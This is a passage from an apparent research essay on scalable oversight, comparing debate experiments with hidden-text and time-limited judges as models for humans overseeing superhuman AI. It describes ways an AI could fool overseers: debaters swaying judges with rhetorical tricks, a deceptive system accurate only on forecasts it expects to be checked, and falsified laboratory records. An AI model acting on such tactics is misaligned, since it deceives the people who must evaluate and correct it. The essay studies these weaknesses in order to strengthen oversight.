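Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 were statistically significant. In another condition, the researchers instructed half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic, which lowered average accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, but did little for the other judges. Debate therefore helps some model judges, but not reliably.

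The researchers think the models did well alone because they had seen the facts in training. The human judges presumably hadn't. By the tests used earlier for a reading limit, these judges were limited by knowledge, because an encyclopedia page would have settled most of the questions in a minute. The experiment resembles hidden text more than it seems, except that nobody verified quotations. When one debater said that Frontier was the faster machine and the other denied it, a judge could only go by which claim sounded more plausible. This may be why people reached only 57.6% accuracy here, against 88% in the hidden-text debates that Khan and colleagues ran.

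When judges must rely on plausibility, debaters can exploit their biases. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a short detective story. In some debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick, such as padding its speeches, adding jargon or arguing from a logical fallacy. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story.

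The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Speaking order mattered more, with people picking the right suspect 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. People who could tell which side was using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but only about 30% could tell.

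These tricks probably have a smaller effect than 8.6 points in an average debate, because the researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one model judge. The participants also hadn't read the stories, so the study shows a weakness of judges who can't see the text, but not whether people who knew the whole case would fall for the same tricks. Full access is unlikely to be a complete defence, since the maths judge in the training experiment could see everything and still fell for bluster.

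### From hidden text to skill gaps

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested four judges both with a hidden article and on closed questions, where nothing was hidden. This is the most direct evidence on whether debate that helps in the first setting also helps a judge who merely lacks skill. With the article hidden, three of the judges did better with debate than when answering alone. On closed questions, debate helped one of those three, made no clear difference to another, and hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini was judging copies of itself, so it wasn't weaker than the debaters. Debate therefore helped one of the two judges that gave it a fair test, and that result is fragile.

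Debate's advantage over a consultant who is wrong half the time generalizes better, since it appeared in both kinds of task. But this result is less useful, because it may be due more to the weakness of that kind of consultancy than to the strength of debate. When consultants defended their own solutions, debate won in three of five pairs.

Failure may be easier to predict than success. Debates about hidden articles did not help Gemma 7B, and debates on closed questions made it worse. A judge that can't use a relevant quotation probably can't follow a proof either. But Gemma 7B is only one model, and the evidence on GPT-3.5 is mixed. Valentine reports no clear benefit for it in hidden-text debates, while Kenton's team found that debate helped it on both kinds of task.

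Hidden text probably works so well because it supplies both conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others in the code and logic experiments. A critic who has read the story almost always knows more about the answer than a judge who hasn't, and certified quotes spare the judge much of the checking. When nothing is hidden, the critic may be no better than the judge at spotting a wrong answer, and the judge has to do the checking itself. A hidden-text experiment can't show whether either condition would hold in that setting, so researchers who want to use debate on a new task should measure both directly.

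## Which restriction better represents people overseeing a superhuman system

A restricted judge is a good stand-in for the people overseeing a superhuman system if the help that works for the judge would also work for those people, and for the same reason.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, divides the capacity for oversight into understanding, which takes expertise, and the resources to exercise control, such as staff and monitoring tools. Hiding information mostly limits overseers' understanding, while a time limit reduces their resources. The better choice therefore depends partly on whether overseers will run short of understanding or resources first.

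### The case for hidden text

Michael and colleagues consider hidden text the closer match. Spelled out, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models can draw on far more information than any person who supervises them.
2. So the main difference between a superhuman system and its overseers will be that the system knows things they don't.
3. Hiding the text puts a judge in that position, whereas a judge who can skim picks up some of what the advocates know.
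4. So hidden text is the better simulation.

Khan and colleagues rely on the same idea when they hide a story from the judge to simulate a weaker model judging stronger ones.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is less secure because much of what a model knows comes from public text. An overseer who doubts a system's claim about a drug trial can read the trial report, whereas a hidden-text judge can't read the story. But the overseer doesn't have time to read thousands of trial reports, which is an argument for time limits. Hidden text fits best when overseers can't get the source because it is private or was never written down.

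Unwritten knowledge is a problem for the third premise. Fluent English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but few could explain why. If two debaters disagree about whether a phrase sounds natural in a language the judge doesn't speak, neither has a decisive passage to quote. They could list similar phrases, but the judge would have to trust that the list was representative. Michael and colleagues suspect that such knowledge may be a useful part of what powerful systems know.

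A genuine quotation can settle a question about a story because, barring an unreliable narrator, what the text says happened did happen. A quotation from a scientific paper only proves that somebody wrote it. Michael and colleagues suggest other kinds of evidence, such as running a disputed program, linking to web pages, and having debaters propose experiments for the judge to carry out. Running a program is about as good as a verified quotation. An experiment might be too, but it could take months.

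Judges needed to see very little of each story, but a longer source would give a dishonest advocate more misleading passages to pick from.

All of this makes the story a best case, so hidden-text experiments are still informative when a method fails. If advocates can't get a short, quotable story across to a judge, they will hardly manage it with an expert's intuition. But hidden-text experiments have mostly produced successes, and success in a best case tells us much less.

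### The case for time limits

In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues describe two situations in which people can't readily check an answer. One is dense technical text that requires expert knowledge, and the other is long text in which anyone could find the answer, given enough time. They chose to study long text, and an argument that it is the better model might go as follows:

1. Developers will be able to open most of what an AI system produces, including its code, logs and papers.
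2. The system will produce far more than they can read.
3. So overseers will mostly miss problems because they never got to them, and not because the material was out of reach.
4. A judge with a short time limit misses things for the same reason.

Programming is a good place to check the second premise because people already oversee a great deal of AI work in it. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5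 times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | 50% | 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and the typical pull request was 1.7 times as long, so the number of lines per reviewer probably more than tripled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. As the second premise predicts, reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention and gave very little of it to the extra work.

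Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that pull requests are outpacing reviewers across organizations and that people disagree sharply about how to respond. Some think people must stay involved at every step, while the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review code.

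*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied public code for AI research. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from the contributors who appeared to automate the most. This comparison overstates the effect of AI, because humans reviewed only about 50% of these contributors' pull requests even before agentic tools existed. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap in review rates between ordinary AI and non-AI pull requests.

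At the company He and colleagues studied, less reading did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers can fix or undo only the faults they notice, and He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects.

The study also shows how busy overseers differ from the judges in time-limited experiments. The company's reviewers commented on some changes, approved some with little scrutiny, and never looked at a third of the changes. Deciding what to read was a large part of their job, whereas a judge in a QuALITY experiment gets one story and five minutes for it.

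The judge also gets a question, such as what the alien ship's main concern is, and a list of possible answers. But a reviewer of a superhuman system's work has to find out whether anything in it is wrong. A closer simulation might give judges an hour, 20 stories and 20 summaries, and ask which summaries contain a false claim.

### Can overseers buy more time?

An obvious objection to time limits is that money can buy more review time but can't always buy knowledge. The company's active developers each submitted about 44 pull requests in April 2026. If they were all of median size and careful reading goes at 400 lines an hour, reading one developer's output would take about seven hours a month. The true figure is higher because a few pull requests are huge, but a company that wanted people to read everything could probably afford it.

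In training, developers could also collect fewer judgments and give people more time for each. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a forum post, suggests that larger models may learn more from each example, in which case the best strategy might be to collect far fewer and much more expensive labels. With 10,000 hours of human work, people could judge 100,000 answers for six minutes each or 1,000 answers for ten hours each. If developers choose ten hours per answer, an experiment with a five-minute limit simulates a time shortage that their overseers won't face.

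*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are very harmful, gives two reasons why more checking may not work. First, if an AI does the checking, someone has to check that AI, and as long as a person is accountable, the final check falls to a human reviewer with limited capacity. Second, as AI systems get more accurate, the remaining errors get rarer, and inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors.

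Reviewers could spend far more time on each error they catch as errors become rarer. Suppose each check takes ten minutes, one item in 20 is wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They then spend about four hours per error caught (20 × 10 / 0.8 = 250 minutes). If only one item in 1,000 is wrong, and bored reviewers catch half the errors, they spend about 333 hours per error caught. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant also rises with the AI's accuracy.

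Neither time limits nor hidden information simulates boredom. Judges in the two-option experiments know that the advocates defend a wrong answer half the time, so they have more reason to stay suspicious than someone who has approved 600 correct answers in a row.

Adding people also isn't equivalent to extending a deadline. At 250 words a minute, four people with five minutes each could read a whole QuALITY story between them, but each would know only part of it until they told each other what they had read. Talking didn't help the human groups in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where 63.0% of members were right before a discussion and 62.2% were right after. But everyone in a group had read the same debate, so they had little to tell each other. People who had read different parts of a story might do better.

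On the other hand, adding people can add knowledge as well as time. Even the best experts know only one narrow area, so Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use experts' partial answers to evaluate AI systems without knowing the right answers. For example, a cardiologist who doesn't know what a patient has may still be able to say that it isn't heart disease.

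For example, suppose that for each patient, an AI system chooses among four diagnoses and a specialist has ruled out one of the three wrong ones, picked at random. A system that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the ruled-out diagnosis for 10% of patients. Multiplying that 10% by three gives the system's error rate, even though nobody knows what any patient has. A single judge who has a time limit or can't read the story is a poor model of an organization that can pool knowledge like this.

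The other main objection is that the gap between five minutes and half an hour is small compared with the gap a real overseer could face. A judge with five minutes for a story has between a third and a sixth of the time needed to read it. At 400 lines an hour, a million-line program would take 2,500 hours to read, so someone with a free afternoon has about a six-hundredth of the time they need. Parrish and colleagues write that their 90-second limit makes the task "more artificial than we'd like". This is a good objection to the time limits researchers have used so far, but a weaker one to time limits in general, because an experimenter could use a much longer text.

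### The case for neither

1. A superhuman system will probably outdo its overseers at reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, all at once.
2. A time limit or a hidden text leaves the judge about as good at reasoning as before.
3. Help that fills one gap may be useless to a judge who has other gaps too.
4. So success with either restriction says little about overseeing a superhuman system.

The first premise comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose 2024 study calls the hidden-text judge "artificially" limited. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* goes further in an appendix, stating that no current experiment, including its own, can fully recreate the situation people worry about, and that every way of creating a gap has its own limits.

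The third premise matters most. Suppose that debate shows the judge the decisive evidence 90% of the time, and that the judge understands it 95% of the time. The judge then has what they need on about 86% of questions. If the judge understands the evidence only 30% of the time, the figure falls to 27%. An experiment with science fiction stories measures how well advocates find evidence, because almost any adult can understand a line of dialogue. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a harder case, in which people have to give feedback on an AI-written scientific report without understanding the science or its implications, even though they can read the whole report for as long as they like.

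People may also lose the ability to tell whether oversight is working. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) distinguishes bounded differences in capability from radical ones, where overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough on their own for the usual checks to work. Outsiders routinely evaluate central banks, even though the banks change the conditions by which people judge them. Under a radical difference, the system might be the only one able to tell whether a measure of its performance still captured what people cared about. No experiment with an answer key can reproduce this, because people overseeing such a system would have no key.

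Defenders of the two restrictions can reply that experimenters can measure and vary a narrow gap. With a broad gap, they often can't tell how large it is or which part of it caused a failure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate lowered one model judge's accuracy, and the researchers suggested that the judge might have been too similar to the debaters. For the weakest judges, they suggested the opposite. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers call them tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

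Researchers can measure a gap in general capability, at least between models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats oversight as a game and gives each player an Elo rating for that game, which depends on the player's general capability. The rating rises steadily over a middle range and is flat at both ends, where a player is either too weak to do the task at all or has no room to improve. If human overseers could end up on the lower flat part, results from the middle range won't extend to wide gaps.

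Another reply is that a method that fails with a narrow gap is unlikely to work with a wider one. If a dishonest advocate regularly fools a judge who lacks only the story, the advocate will probably also fool a judge who lacks the story and reasons badly. But a method can also fail by adding nothing to what judges manage alone, and that may happen because the gap is too narrow. Michael and colleagues explain the failed experiments with skimming judges this way. Researchers who dropped debate in 2022 because it didn't help people who had five minutes with a story may have been mistaken.

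The argument that neither restriction represents overseers better is probably correct about what experiments can prove, but it doesn't help much with choosing an experiment. Overseers will face many different problems, and some are much closer to one restriction than to the other.

### Four things to oversee

| | What would help the overseer | Closer restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A million-line program, open to inspection | More time, or someone to point out the right lines | Time limit |
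| A laboratory's private data | Access to the data | Hidden text |
| A short proof no one can follow | More skill, or a program that checks proofs | Neither |
| A forecast the system can't explain | A record of past forecasts | Neither |

An overseer of the million-line program can search it, run parts of it, and read the code around any line that an advocate points to. A hidden-text judge can do none of this. But in an hour the overseer can read about 400 lines, or 0.04% of the program, a far smaller share than any judge in these experiments read of a story. So the overseer depends on advocates for where to look almost as much as a hidden-text judge does, but can check the code they point to.

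An AI system might run 10,000 experiments in a company's laboratory and report to a regulator that a new compound is safe. The regulator has expert chemists and several months, but sees only the report. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a similar situation, in which the AI privately knows how good its proposed action is and the human privately knows what she wants. In some cases the AI knows that the action is harmful and that shutting it down would help, but the human trusts her earlier expectations and doesn't step in. The paper attributes this avoidable harm to their inability to communicate credibly about oversight.

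Certified quotes partly solve that problem in the experiments, because the judge knows that a quoted line is real. In the laboratory, the system may have written the records itself, so an accurate quote could still come from a falsified record. The regulator might also have the legal power to demand the data. The problem would then be time, since someone would have to read the records of 10,000 experiments.

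If nobody can follow a one-page proof, another week won't help much. A short time limit would simulate only the easier case, where a week is enough. Hiding some of the lines wouldn't simulate the difficulty either, since the overseer already has the whole proof. The experiments with weaker judge models and no hidden information come closest to this situation.

If a program checks a formal version of the proof, people only have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, but there is no such program for checking a one-page argument that a new AI system is safe to release.

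Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that a certain bridge will need closing within a year, and the only reason it can give is that the bridge resembles others that did. There is no passage for an advocate to reveal, even though the system seems to be hiding information, and extra time won't produce one. The overseer can instead check how often the system's 70% forecasts came true. With 100 of them, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so this check would detect a system whose 70% forecasts come true 50% of the time, but it might not detect one whose forecasts come true 62% of the time.

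A track record helps overseers judge only forecasts that come in large numbers and resolve soon. A deceptive system could also be accurate on every forecast its overseers were going to check.

Neither restriction covers the short proof or the unexplained forecast, which are arguably the cases that worry people most about superhuman systems. The program and the private data are more like the oversight people do now. The program seems the more common problem, at least for people inside an AI company, who can open nearly everything their systems write. Outside auditors and regulators are more likely to be in the hidden-text judge's position.

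### Which restriction is the stricter test?

A perfectly sensible judge who has read a debate about a story they can't see can't get worse if they are also given the story, because they could ignore it. So if a method gets hidden-text judges to 85%, it should get judges with the same transcript, the same amount of time and the story to at least 85%. In that sense, hidden text is the stricter test.

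This argument has two problems. Judges don't always ignore information they would be better off ignoring. One model judge, for example, did worse when it was allowed one or two checks against the text. A time-limited judge also has less time than a hidden-text judge. The sessions that Michael and colleagues ran averaged about 1,000 words, which take four minutes to read. A judge with five minutes would have one minute left for the story, and a judge with 90 seconds wouldn't get halfway through the transcript. A method that relies on long, careful exchanges could therefore work well for a hidden-text judge and badly for a hurried one.

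Hiding the text is also a more lenient test than limiting time if passing means improving on what the judge could do alone. A judge who can't see the story starts close to guessing, so almost any relevant quote helps, whereas a method has to beat what a judge with limited time can find by skimming. If judges score 80% with a method's help, they gain 20 points if they would have scored 60% without the story, but only 10 if they would have scored 70% after skimming it.

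Existing results suggest that passing one test doesn't imply passing the other, in either direction. Debates helped judges who couldn't see the text, but arguments added nothing for people who could skim it. The studies made different comparisons, which weakens this evidence. In the other direction, the chatbot that Bowman and colleagues tested helped people who could check its claims against the story. Without the story, those people would have had to trust the chatbot, and their gains might well have disappeared, though nobody has run that experiment.

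A method that passes both tests might still fail when nothing is hidden and the judge isn't clever enough. Debate has had mixed results in that setting.

A five-minute limit combined with a much longer source, such as a shelf of books instead of one story, would probably represent most overseers better than either restriction in its current form. As the source grew, judges would learn less by skimming, until their unaided accuracy was about the same as that of someone who had never seen it. They would then need advocates as much as hidden-text judges do, but they could still open any book to a page an advocate had quoted, read the page before it, or search for a name that an advocate said never came up. Someone overseeing a million-line program seems to be in a similar position.
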